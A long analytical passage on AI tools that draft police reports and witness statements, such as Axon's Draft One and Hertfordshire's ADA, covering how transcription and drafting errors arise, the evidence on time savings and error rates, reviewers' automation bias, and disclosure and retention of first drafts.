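- The officer must change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words, although a department can choose to show a reminder instead of enforcing this.

Moving words around and filling gaps both count towards the required changes. With a 10 per cent threshold and a 400-word draft, Ames could meet the requirement by describing the struggle in 40 words and leaving the rest as the model wrote it.

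Finally, she types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report, that it accurately represents her "recollection of the reported events", and that she is willing to testify to it. Departments can reword the statement. If the department uses Axon's own records software, the report goes to a supervisor. Otherwise, she copies the text into another company's system. She can copy up to half of it, 250 characters at a time, before signing.

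In Aurora, Colorado, officers typically paste the draft into a Word document, revise it there and then transfer it to the records system, according to the Denver newspaper Westword. Axon's log does not record changes made in Word, and Axon keeps the first draft only if the department has turned that option on.

### Where errors enter

The table follows five moments in Reed's arrest through the software. The errors are invented, but the technology is prone to all of them.

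| On the street | In the transcript | In the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reed says "I'm not fighting you" | "I'm fighting you" | Reed stated that he was fighting me. |
| Reed shouts "Let go of my arm" | The same words, attributed to Ames | I ordered Reed to let go of my arm. |
| Ames's radio describes a man with a knife at another address | The dispatcher's words, with nothing to show that they concern another call | Dispatch advised that the man had a knife. |
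| Ames asks Reed whether he has been inside the pharmacy, and he shakes his head | The question, then nothing | Reed did not answer. |
| Ames says that a caller saw him trying doors, and Reed says "yeah" to show he has heard | "Yeah" | Reed admitted trying the doors. |

Speech recognition picks the words that best fit both the sound and the usual order of words. A short word like "not" can be almost inaudible under traffic and shouting, and the sentence still makes sense without it, so the software may omit it. Axon puts the average accuracy of its transcription at 80 per cent, rising to the high nineties with clearer audio. If the 80 per cent figure counts words, a ten-minute recording with 1,500 spoken words would contain about 300 errors. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" counts the same as any other error, so the average is a poor guide to whether the software transcribed the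 few words that matter correctly.

Speaker attribution is hardest when people talk over each other. Ames's microphone normally picks up her own voice best, but in a struggle Reed's mouth is almost as close to it. Either of them could plausibly say "Let go of my arm." Reed said it because Ames was holding him, but if the software attributes the words to Ames, they describe an assault on her.

The language model works from a transcript, so it cannot check the audio. The American Civil Liberties Union warned in a white paper (ACLU, 2024) that transcription errors may compound the model's own tendency to get facts wrong or invent them. Readers know to be careful with a garbled transcript, but the same mistakes look like facts in a clean paragraph.

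"Yeah" can mean "yes", "go on" or "I heard you", depending on the tone, which a transcript leaves out. Police reports are full of verbs like "admitted" and "confirmed", so a model that writes in their style can easily turn Reed's acknowledgement into a confession. Axon advises officers to repeat back what people tell them. If Ames had asked, "So you did try the doors?", Reed's answer would probably have made his meaning clear.

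The draft omits Reed's shake of the head because Draft One cannot include anything that nobody said aloud. A prosecutor might therefore mistake Reed's denial for an evasive silence. Axon's remedy is for officers to describe aloud, as they work, what they see and why they are acting. Mike Collier, assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, says this makes reports more accurate, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

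Narration probably adds detail, and Ames's spoken account would at least date from that night. But if she tells her camera, "He just punched me," the transcript and the draft will both include a punch based on what she believed had happened.

### The officer who became a frog

The best-known error so far came from background sound. In December 2025, an AI-drafted report in Heber City, Utah, stated that a police officer had turned into a frog, because the officer's body camera had picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing at the scene. Police Sergeant Keel told the television station FOX 13 that this was when the department learned "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports" (FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*).

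News accounts leave some doubt about which product was responsible. The radio station WDBO names Draft One, while FOX 13 reports that the department had begun testing a competitor, Code Four, that same month. The cause would be much the same with either product. A transcript contains only words, so lines from a television look like lines from a person in the room, and a model instructed to write up an incident will tend to include them in its account.

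The frog error was harmless because nobody could believe it. Dialogue picked up from a crime drama would have been more dangerous, since a line like "drop the knife" is plausible in a police report. The errors that Draft One plants to check whether officers review their drafts are as absurd as the frog. An officer who deletes a sentence about squirrels has shown that she read it, but not that she compared the plausible sentences with the recording.

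### What happens to the picture

Draft One does not use the picture. Berghammer, describing report-writing systems in general, says they may also convert video into images and detect objects in them, but Axon's 2026 guide describes no such step. In Reed's case, little is lost by ignoring the picture in Ames's footage, which is nearly black, but more is lost with the bystander's video. If Ames's department had that file in Axon Evidence, she could select it for her draft, but the software would use only the soundtrack, which is mostly traffic recorded from across the road.

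Axon's newer product, Form One, is a browser extension that suggests entries for the boxes on a report form. It too appears to work from words, since Axon's *Detailed Use Case Description* lists its inputs as body-camera transcripts, officer dictation and "other available structured inputs". Axon's March release notes (Axon, 2026) describe it less exactly, as a tool that analyses camera footage and the officer's narration. The notes also list AI summaries of images and documents as coming soon to Axon's evidence software, and a later drafting tool could draw on them.

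The same release notes announced a setting that lets an officer draft from a transcript without permission to watch the video or listen to the audio. Some agencies stop officers from viewing footage before they write a report, so that the report reflects only what they remember. Draft One would defeat that purpose, because the draft would give Ames the recorded words, along with any errors, and she would be unable to check it against the recording.

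### Axon's published method

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system copes with poor transcripts from automatic speech recognition (ASR). Most of the team work for Axon, and the design closely matches Draft One. According to the paper, the main sources of trouble are vehicle noise, police radios and people talking at once, which can lead the software to assign one person's words to another.

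Their method does not repair the transcript. The system passes it to the language model as it is, with a prompt that contains detailed instructions on quality and safety, and relies on four restrictions:

1. The model does not predict the type of incident, the charge or whether there was an arrest. The officer enters these, and the system keeps them away from the model so that they cannot colour the narrative.
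2. Where the transcript does not contain enough information, the model writes an INSERT gap instead of guessing.
3. The officer has to edit every gap before going on.
4. The officer has to sign the edited text with a full name.

The gaps are the most useful part of the design, but they deal only with missing information. If the transcript reads "I'm fighting you", nothing is missing, so the model has no reason to leave a gap. The first restriction may also be weaker in practice. According to the 2026 guide, when Draft One runs inside Axon's own records software, it includes whatever the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report, and Axon recommends filling in all those fields first. If Ames has already entered "assault on an officer", the model may receive the conclusion the design was meant to withhold.

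To test report quality, 24 experts with backgrounds in law-enforcement equity and inclusion scored 113 pairs of reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which reports the system had helped write.

| Quality | Written without the system | Written with it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

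Kulkarni and colleagues found statistically significant gains only in terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance if the system had no effect. Testing five qualities makes a chance finding more likely, and a common correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which neither result meets. A larger problem is that accuracy was not one of the five qualities. Language models are best at using the right terms in a sensible order, and a report that wrongly says Reed confessed could score 5 for both terminology and coherence. In a later study, which the ACLU summarises, experienced police supervisors rated Draft One reports lower on accuracy than conventional ones.

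### Does it save time?

Vendors sell these products mainly on speed. When Axon launched Draft One, it quoted an officer at a department testing the product who reported spending 82 per cent less time on reports. Axon now claims on its website that Draft One cuts writing time in half, according to Daily Press. Kulkarni and colleagues give a lower figure, with users reporting that they saved an average of 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81 per cent of the usual time.

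The best test of these claims comes from Manchester, New Hampshire, where Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 85 patrol officers either to use Draft One or to write reports as usual. Their study, *No man's hand*, appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*. Barter worked for the Manchester police, who wanted to test the product before adopting it fully.

The 42 officers in the AI group watched a 17-minute training video in May 2024, and the other 43 worked as before. For each of 755 reports, the researchers measured the time between an officer opening the report in the records system and submitting it for review. They told the AI group to open the report before generating a draft, so the measured time included drafting. Their statistical model accounted for some officers being faster than others.

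The analysis the researchers had committed to in advance found an average saving of 30 minutes, but the margin of error ran from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost, so the result is nearly useless by itself. The range was this wide because of a few very long times, which probably came from officers opening a report and returning to it much later.

The additional checks are more informative. When Adams and colleagues dropped the longest 5 per cent of reports, the conventional ones took about 47 minutes on average and the AI-assisted ones about 3 minutes longer. Given the margin of error, the software could have saved at most about 4 minutes per report, well short of the 22 that Axon's users reported. For reports that took less than an hour, the difference was under half a minute. A comparison of both groups before and during the trial, covering 6,084 reports over a year, also found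 no significant effect.

Draft One may have had little room to help because many officers already use templates for common incidents, and the narrative is only part of a report. Officers also have to enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of property, which Draft One did not do for them. Axon designed Form One to speed up that work, but no independent trial of it seems to have been published.

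The trial covered a single department and a 2024 version of the product, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Models have improved greatly since then, and Axon has added the screen that asks for missing details before drafting. Better drafts might need fewer corrections, but the officer still has to supply those details and check the draft. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the current version, so its effect on speed is unknown.

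Officers' impressions of time saved are a poor substitute for timing the work. For *Writing at the speed of hype* (2025), Boehme, Adams and colleagues went back to the officers in the Manchester experiment and asked about their experience. About half believed that Draft One had saved them time, Adams told RTI International. Daily Press presents this follow-up as a sign of improvement in time and quality, but it measured officers' opinions. Axon told Proof News (*Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*) that Draft One saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year. That total probably has the same weakness, since it comes to 22 minutes a report, almost exactly the average that Kulkarni and colleagues took from users' claims.

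Departments that tried the product have come to different conclusions, mostly without measuring:

- Anchorage, Alaska, ran a three-month trial in 2024 and decided not to continue for the time being. The police had hoped for significant savings, but "we did not find that to be the case", deputy chief Gina Burington told city assembly members (Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024)). According to the digital-rights group EFF, she explained that the time officers spent reviewing drafts ate into the time they had saved on writing.
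- Grover Beach, California, dropped Draft One after a free 90-day trial. One officer told New Times that it saved five to ten minutes on a report that takes two to three hours. At $65 per officer per month, the 24-officer department would have paid about $18,700 a year.
- In Fresno, California, officers spoke of saving 20 or 30 minutes per report, but the department had not formally analysed the 2,000 or more drafts it had generated by November 2024 (KVPR (2024)). The chief later estimated a 20 per cent saving and acknowledged having no scientific way to calculate it, according to Gov1's *Can AI help police do their jobs?*.

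The Anchorage result deserves more weight than the favourable impressions, because the police there had good reason to want the product to work. Police in Hertfordshire, England, had a worse experience with a different tool, which turned audio from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. According to the ACLU's summary, *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

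Barter told Proof News that Draft One feels faster because there is "a lot less thinking to do". That may cause problems in court. Adams, a former police officer, argues that people remember what they write much better than what they review. Ames may have to testify a year after the arrest, and the statement she signed describes the report as her recollection. Adams suggests that officers start with their own notes or a spoken account, let the model organize that material, and then go through every sentence themselves. Draft One's notes screen allows this, but officers can skip it.

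### How widely police use it

No public source gives a current number of agencies using Draft One or its competitors. Kulkarni and colleagues reported that 326 police agencies were piloting their system in early 2025. That was a little under 2 per cent of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States, though some of the largest may employ far more officers than average. In November 2025, Axon's president, Josh Isner, described Draft One as the fastest-adopted product in the company's history (CUNY's *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025)).

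The volume of reports was also modest at first. Axon's 100,000 reports in the first year are not many more than the roughly 90,000 that Fresno's officers alone write annually. Sales figures suggest use has grown since. Proof News reports that Axon booked $750 million for its AI subscription plan in 2025, about a tenth of its total bookings, though the plan covers several products besides report writing.

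Departments have also widened the range of cases. Fresno began with misdemeanours and planned to add felonies in 2025. Boulder, Colorado, started with minor incidents in January 2024, while Axon was still testing the product. Boulder's chief told the US Justice Department's COPS Office that the department now uses Draft One for everything, including a violent domestic case and a sexual assault, because the reports impressed district attorneys. Axon's default settings exclude such serious cases.

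Code Four and Policereports.ai are among the smaller competitors. Policereports.ai promises much the same time saving as Axon in a sponsored article, *Cut your report writing time in half while improving report quality*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, individual officers are also turning to publicly available AI tools instead of police products. An officer who pastes notes into a general chatbot gets a draft without bracketed gaps, a signed acknowledgement or an entry in the department's audit trail, and the department may never find out.

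## Checking a draft or summary against the recording

Vendors make the officer who signs a draft responsible for its accuracy. Officer Ames would catch an absurd error, such as a mention of a frog, by reading her draft through, but to catch a missing "not" she has to compare the draft with the recording. That takes longer, and how much it helps depends on how often the software makes errors and how many of them a reviewer notices.

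### One claim at a time

Before opening the draft, Ames should play the recording through once and note everything that she, the prosecutor or Reed's lawyer might later rely on. She does this first because someone who has just read "I'm fighting you" will tend to hear those words in unclear audio.

Next she splits the draft into single claims. "Reed pulled away and punched me" contains two. "Reed admitted trying the doors" also contains two, that he spoke and that his words were an admission, and the first may be true without the second. For each claim she finds the moment in the recording, writes down the time, and marks the claim as supported, unsupported or uncertain.

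Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, used a form for this kind of review. For each reported event, the reviewer records whether the recording bears it out, whether the timing is right, who acted, who was on the receiving end, and whether the description adds any detail of its own. The separate question about the actor would catch a draft that has the right words in the wrong mouth. Part of Ames's check might look like this:

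| Claim in the draft | What she finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ames stopped Reed outside the pharmacy | 02.10: the shopfront is in view as she speaks to him | Supported |
| Dispatch advised that the man had a knife | 01.55: the dispatcher is describing another address | Unsupported |
| Reed stated that he was fighting Ames | 03.41: "I'm" and "fighting you", with a short sound between them under the traffic | Uncertain |
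| Ames ordered Reed to let go of her arm | 03.43: Reed says the words | Unsupported |
| Reed punched Ames in the shoulder | 03.46: a thud and a jolt, with the picture nearly black | Uncertain |

The marks describe only the recording. Mustafa and Husain point out that a supported event matches the record, which may differ from what happened. An uncertain or unsupported claim can also be true. If Ames felt a blow to her shoulder, she can write that in her own words, as her memory, but she should not keep the model's sentence about a punch just because it sounds right.

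Ames can't find omissions by checking the draft's sentences, so she has to go back to the notes she made on the first viewing and look for each item in the draft. She would find that the draft recorded Reed's shake of the head as a failure to answer. If she is short of time, she should begin with the words that Mustafa and Husain told their models to preserve: negations, numbers, names, commands and threats.

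Suppose a recording lasts ten minutes and the draft contains 20 claims. Playing the recording takes ten minutes, and finding and replaying the moment each claim describes might take another 20. The conventional reports in the Manchester trial took about 47 minutes altogether. Half an hour of checking would use up most of the 80 to 90 per cent time saving that some vendors have claimed, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

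### A test on 27 recordings

In a November 2026 study, Mustafa and Husain of the University of Surrey also measured how often software that analyses both picture and sound describes body-camera footage wrongly. They knew of no earlier published evaluation of such systems on police footage, although vendors have begun to sell them. Code Four, for example, draws details from video, according to TechSpot.

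The researchers collected 27 UK body-camera recordings, 118 minutes in total, of incidents involving 16 police forces. News outlets had published 24 of them and police forces the other three. The recordings last from 26 seconds to almost 16 minutes. The researchers cut out studio shots, CCTV and anything with a broadcaster's captions. Two annotators then agreed on a transcript and a list of 53 events, each with a start time, an end time and one of 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use.

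The study compared four pipelines, or chains of programs that turn a recording into a list of events and a transcript. Three used general models released in 2026: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The fourth, the hybrid, combined a program that describes pictures with one that transcribes sound, both of which Mustafa had helped develop. In every pipeline, OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the events by type and identified who had done what to whom, using only the text. It could not add, remove or retime events.

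The researchers used five measures of accuracy:

- **Word error rate** is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken.
- **Speaker accuracy** is the share of utterances that the pipeline attributed to the right kind of speaker: an officer, a member of the public or someone else. An utterance that the pipeline missed counts as an error.
- **Event F1** combines the share of reported events that match one on the annotators' list with the share of listed events that the pipeline found. A low value for either pulls the score down. Events match if they have the same type and overlap enough in time.
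- **Time overlap** is the number of seconds that two matched events share, divided by the number that either covers. If handcuffing runs from second 10 to second 20 and the pipeline puts it at 14 to 24, the overlap is 6 out of 14, or 0.43. A match needs at least 0.3.
- **Unsupported events** is the share of reported events that the recording does not bear out, according to an automated judge.

| Pipeline | Word error rate | Speaker accuracy | Event F1 | Time overlap | Unsupported events |
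|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 5.7% | 72.3% | 63.1 | 0.44 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 69.2% | 60.6 | 0.35 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 63.8% | 52.0 | 0.41 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 52.4% | 49.7 | 0.38 | 29.5% |

The hybrid scored best on every measure, but its 2.5-point lead over Gemini in F1 amounts to little more than one event out of the 53 on the list.

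The hybrid got nearly all the words right but missed 27.7 per cent of the utterances or attributed them to the wrong kind of speaker. In a struggle between two people, misattribution is more damaging than a wrong word because it can attribute Reed's words to Ames.

Missed events may also be more common than invented ones. If the hybrid reported about as many events as the annotators listed, an F1 of 63.1 means that it missed, mislabelled or misplaced about 37 per cent of the listed events, while 13.6 per cent of the events it reported were unsupported. A reviewer who checks only the claims in a draft would not find the events it left out.

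All four pipelines did worse on long recordings and worst on noisy ones. The table gives the event F1 for each group, with the number of recordings in brackets.

| Recordings | Hybrid | Gemini | Qwen | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes (8) | 68.3 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 53.6 |
| 2 to 5 minutes (12) | 58.9 | 50.4 | 42.1 | 40.8 |
| Over 5 minutes (7) | 53.0 | 52.1 | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| Mostly shouting or crowd noise (3) | 49.7 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 37.8 |

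The noisy group contains only three recordings, and the list averages two events per recording, so a few events probably decided those scores. The direction of the result is still plausible, and it is bad for Reed, whose arrest was full of traffic noise and shouting. The images might not have helped either, because every pipeline received one frame per second, so nine seconds of struggle would have produced only about nine frames.

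### How far to trust the 13.6 per cent

The automated judge was another AI model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro from ByteDance. It received the recording and one reported event at a time and had to answer "supported" or "unsupported". Mustafa and Husain tested it on 100 reported events, 25 from each pipeline. Two people labelled the events without knowing which pipeline had produced them or what the judge had decided, then settled their disagreements.

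The human reviewers counted 75 events as supported and 25 as unsupported. The judge agreed on 96 of the 100. It rejected three of the supported events and accepted one of the unsupported ones. Accepting an unsupported event is the dangerous mistake. With only 25 unsupported events in the sample, the true rate of that mistake could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to almost 20 per cent.

The judge also rejects some good events, which inflates the measured rate. If it wrongly rejects 4 per cent of good events and catches 96 per cent of bad ones, a measured rate of 13.6 per cent corresponds to a true rate of about 10.4 per cent. The definition of "unsupported" is also strict. Of the 25 events that the reviewers counted as unsupported, five were partly right and another five were too unclear to decide.

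The sample could bias the scores in either direction. Mustafa and Husain call it a pilot stress test because published footage over-represents severe and high-profile incidents and leaves out most routine encounters. But the recordings and the news coverage of them were already public, so the commercial models may have been trained on them, which would inflate the scores.

Two AI models drafted the list of events, and the annotators corrected it, much as an officer corrects a drafted police report. Mustafa and Husain acknowledge that this can anchor people to the machine's version and lead them to miss events that neither model proposed. They did not measure how closely the two annotators agreed before settling the list, or report how many events the annotators changed. They also ran each pipeline only once, on the same 27 recordings they used to design their prompts.

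Mustafa and Husain give no confidence interval for the 13.6 per cent. If the hybrid reported about 53 events, roughly seven were unsupported, and a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 25 per cent could have produced that result. No police force has used these pipelines, so the figure does not measure Draft One's performance.

### From an error rate to a single report

Suppose a summary reports 20 events, and each has a 13.6 per cent chance of being unsupported. On average, 2.7 of them will be unsupported. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.864²⁰, or about 95 per cent.

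If a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, the chance that any single event is wrong and uncorrected falls to 2.7 per cent. Across 20 events, the chance that at least one error remains is still about 42 per cent. The 80 per cent is an assumption, so the table shows results for other rates.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Errors left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
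| None | 2.7 | 95% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 76% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 42% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 13% |
| 98% | 0.05 | 5% |

In practice, errors cluster, because one noisy recording can cause several. This makes a flawless summary more likely than the table suggests, but flawed summaries contain more errors on average. Missed errors probably cluster as well, since a tired or hurried reviewer will miss several in the same report.

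Nobody seems to have measured what share of a draft's errors police officers catch. Measuring this would require both the first draft and the final report, and EFF argued in July 2025 that Axon's design left no meaningful way to audit how officers use Draft One.

### Whether reviewers notice

People tend to trust a computer's output over their own observation, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. Mustafa and Husain cite a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people did a simulated flight task. Those with a computer aid that was usually right did worse at monitoring than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. A reviewer of a police draft can likewise overlook what the draft omits and accept its errors.

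Ames is also a witness, so checking the draft against her memory may change the memory. The draft may add details to it that she never noticed. The draft also determines which details she goes over again, and rehearsing some parts of an event can make related parts harder to recall.

An Oklahoma City police sergeant told Fortune (2024) that an AI draft of his report was "100% accurate" and even included something he did not remember hearing, another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car. The recording can confirm that the other officer said it, but the detail is still not the sergeant's own recollection, which is what officers attest to when they sign Axon's standard statement.

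The most direct test is *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), in which 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests. The false details significantly impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident. The effect was strongest among people who identified closely with the police, as most officers presumably do.

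Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: asking people to hunt actively for errors and having them watch the body-camera footage. They call these safeguards "largely effective" in the journal abstract, but describe them as giving only "partial protection" in an abstract for a May 2026 conference. The cautious reading is that both help but neither is enough. The participants had read about the incident rather than lived through it, so Ames's memory of her own arrest should be harder to shift. But watching the footage would help little with a punch that her camera recorded as a black screen.

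According to Discover, earlier research involving Deryn Strange, a member of Spearing's team, suggested that a falsified police report can change what people remember seeing in body-camera video. That is a reason for Ames to write her notes on the recording before she reads the draft, and to keep them.

A supervisor may not catch what the officer missed. In a study by Adams and other researchers, 92 supervisors, who had spent an average of almost 22 years approving reports, rated 80 reports, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. The supervisors did no better than chance at picking out the AI-assisted reports.

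The raters gave the AI-assisted reports lower marks for accuracy. Adams told the ACLU that the estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The result (p = 0.038) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing six qualities at once, although the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six. The marks measure how accurate a report seemed, so a smoothly written sentence about a punch that never happened would not lower them.

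The supervisors' decisions are more worrying than their marks. They were strict, approving only about 22 per cent of reports at first reading, but the rate was about the same for both groups even though they noticed that the AI-assisted reports were less complete.

### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

Police in Hertfordshire, England, logged errors while they tried out ADA, a tool that turned officers' video-call interviews with domestic-abuse victims into witness statements. ADA transcribed the audio and drafted a statement in two or three minutes. The officer then edited the statement, and the victim signed it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, of the Open University, evaluated the first version of ADA in March 2025.

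Some early errors were obvious. The name "Akhilesh Yadav", which belongs to an Indian politician, turned up in a transcript, and rows of asterisks replaced swear words that a court would need to see. The developers fixed these faults quickly, but the fixes caused new ones. Other errors in the log were much harder to spot:

- a description of a woman's height and hair, when the victim had not described her
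- a man's "known history of violence", which the interview did not mention
- a time of "around 18:00" for a threat, when the victim had given no time
- clear weather and an unobstructed view of two people outside a house

The last of these could do the most harm in court. When identification is in dispute, English judges tell juries to consider how good the light was and whether anything blocked the witness's view. Police statements often cover those points so that juries can assess them, and ADA filled them in with answers that helped the prosecution.

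Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also printed passages from an officer's statement next to ADA's version of the same interview. According to the officer, the man pinned the victim down with his hands around the victim's neck for a few seconds and did not squeeze. In ADA's version, the man tried to strangle the victim but stopped "of his own accord". Strangulation is a separate offence in England and Wales, so the difference could change the charge. The officer also wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during a 999 call, while in ADA's version he took it and cut the call off. The officer may have made the mistakes, and only the recording could show which version matches the interview.

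Despite these mistakes, ADA's statements contained fewer than half as many grammatical errors as the officers' (3.9 on average against 8.8), but ADA's were harder to read.

One officer was confident that a misleading statement could not get through, because the officer and the victim both read it before anyone relies on it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird were less sure. They noted that spotting an invented detail depends partly on the interviewer's memory, and concluded that the biggest risk was subtle errors that people miss when they are short of time. Checking already took a lot of time. When a call led to an investigation, the officer's paperwork took 48 minutes longer with ADA.

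The evidence is thin because the trial was on hold during the evaluation, only three of the officers interviewed had used the tool, and the main comparison covered 14 AI statements and eight human ones, many of them from test interviews. By then the developers had a second version ready for testing. The users had asked for a page on which officers could confirm the people, places and times before ADA wrote anything, and for links from each element of the offence to the words in the transcript that proved it. Those features would build much of the claim-by-claim check into the software.

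Tools like these will probably spread. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluation*, expect the Home Office's new National Centre for AI in Policing to speed up their adoption across the UK.

### What an error does to a case

An error that the reviewer misses can advance a case or stop it. Calder and colleagues identified 17 risks of using language models in policing in England and Wales and illustrated them with 42 examples.

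An error in a police summary could affect a defendant's sentence. Defendants plead guilty in 73 per cent of cases in magistrates' courts and 61 per cent in the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases. After a guilty plea, the prosecutor may describe the offence from the summary, with no witness to correct it. If an invention like ADA's "known history of violence" passed from a statement into the summary, the judge could impose too harsh a sentence, while an omission could make the sentence too light. The invented phrase could also influence the defendant's prison category and, years later, a parole decision.

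A sound case could also fail because officers' statements are too alike. Officers at the same incident often write similar statements already, and a language model may make them almost identical. A defence lawyer could compare two of them and suggest that the officers had colluded, even if each had given an honest and separate account.

In 2025, intelligence from West Midlands Police contributed to a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans attending a football match in England. The intelligence included a game between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The force had believed the mistake came from a Google search, but in January 2026 the chief constable told a parliamentary committee that it came from Microsoft's Copilot. Checking the claim against a fixture list would have exposed it.

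Calder and colleagues point out that even if an officer removes an invented detail from a witness statement, the earlier version should still go on the list of unused material that prosecutors give the defence. The defence could then suggest that the witness had changed their story, although the model had made up the detail.

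## Disclosing the machine's part and keeping the first draft

Some errors will get past Officer Ames and her supervisor into the signed report. When one is discovered, in plea talks or at trial, Reed's lawyer will want to know whether Ames or the model wrote the sentence. To find out, the lawyer needs a notice on the report that software drafted it and a saved copy of the first draft to compare with the final version. Until May 2025, no American state required police to provide either.

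### Who wrote the sentence

An officer's own report is one of the defence's best tools for impeaching her, which means giving the jury reasons to doubt her. The hearsay rules limit the use of the report as proof of what happened, but a lawyer can still use it to show that the officer has told the story in two different ways. Under Rule 613 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the lawyer may question her about an earlier statement that conflicts with her testimony, and may usually put the statement itself in evidence once the officer has had a chance to explain or deny it. In federal court, an unsworn statement of this kind can cast doubt on the witness but can't prove the facts in it, while in California it can do both.

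Omissions work in much the same way. If Ames testifies that Reed threatened her but her report doesn't mention a threat, the lawyer will ask why she left it out.

A lawyer who asks these questions assumes that the words in the report, and the gaps, are the officer's own. Suppose the officer testifies that Reed punched Ames once, but her report reads "twice." If she had typed the report herself, she would have to admit a mistake or explain the change. With a machine-drafted report, she can answer that the software wrote "twice" and she overlooked it. That answer hurts her somewhat, because she signed a statement that she had reviewed the report in detail, but it makes the discrepancy look like careless proofreading rather than a change of story. The answer may be true, but without the first draft, the lawyer can't disprove it and an honest officer can't prove it.

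With the first draft, the lawyer can compare the two texts line by line:

| First draft | Signed report | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reed admitted trying the doors. | The same sentence | Ames kept a conclusion that the software had put into words |
| Reed pulled away. | Reed pulled away and punched me. | Ames added the punch while editing |
| Reed stated that he was fighting me. | Reed said something I could not make out. | Ames caught a doubtful sentence and corrected it |
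| I ordered Reed to let go of my arm. | No such sentence | Ames removed a claim, and the lawyer can ask why |

The third line would help Ames because it is evidence that she checked the draft. The second could help either side. She may have added the punch because she remembered it, as an officer is supposed to, but the lawyer can now ask when she remembered it and what she had watched by then.

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that disclosure settles only whether AI wrote the report. In *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, Ferguson lists harder questions, such as whether a model trained on past police reports repeats their biases, how a lawyer can cross-examine anyone about a machine's text, and whether the defence should receive the audit logs. He also notes that a report can be the basis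 for revoking probation, and that most defendants plead guilty before anyone can ask these questions.

That makes the timing of disclosure as important as the duty to disclose. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over impeachment evidence before a defendant pleads guilty. A prosecutor could treat the first draft as impeachment evidence and withhold it from a defendant who takes a plea. Some states require more disclosure, and a draft that pointed to Reed's innocence would be harder to withhold. Ferguson's argument is about risk, and he names no case in which a machine-drafted report led to a wrongful conviction. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because people could seldom have traced an error to the software.

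### Deleted by design

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and marketing materials, as well as public records from dozens of police agencies. At that time, the product did not save the first draft or any later version. An officer using it with another company's records system pasted the text into the report, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. If an officer had generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could check whether the model had interpreted the recording the same way each time.

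Axon chose not to store original drafts. A senior product manager explained the decision at a round-table discussion, saying "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its police customers and for prosecutors. This amounts to an admission that a defendant might be entitled to see the drafts. Deletion would also leave Reed with little remedy. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood*, he would have to prove that the police had acted in bad faith, which would be hard because Ames had only closed a browser tab.

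Axon pointed to its audit logs as the main safeguard, but they recorded little more than an officer requesting a draft, signing the acknowledgement or changing a setting. EFF found no function for listing every officer who had used Draft One or every report written with it, so an auditor would have had to open the logs one officer or one report at a time.

A department could count its machine-drafted reports only if each one carried a disclosure. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida put one at the bottom of each report. When EFF asked for a list, staff searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025, or roughly 25 a day. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, a department that Axon had promoted as a customer, replied that they could not produce such a list. According to Ferguson, who cites an investigative news report, Lafayette and Fort Collins,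 Colorado, had deliberately switched off the product's default disclosures.

Axon knew which reports had begun as machine drafts even when a police department using its software had trouble finding out. In August 2024, a Politico journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports. An Axon representative first told the department that no filter existed, then wrote that the company tracked those reports internally and had exported the data. An administrator in Frederick wrote to Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." Axon also told the department about a bug that had let officers, at least three times, get around the checks meant to make them read a draft before submitting it.

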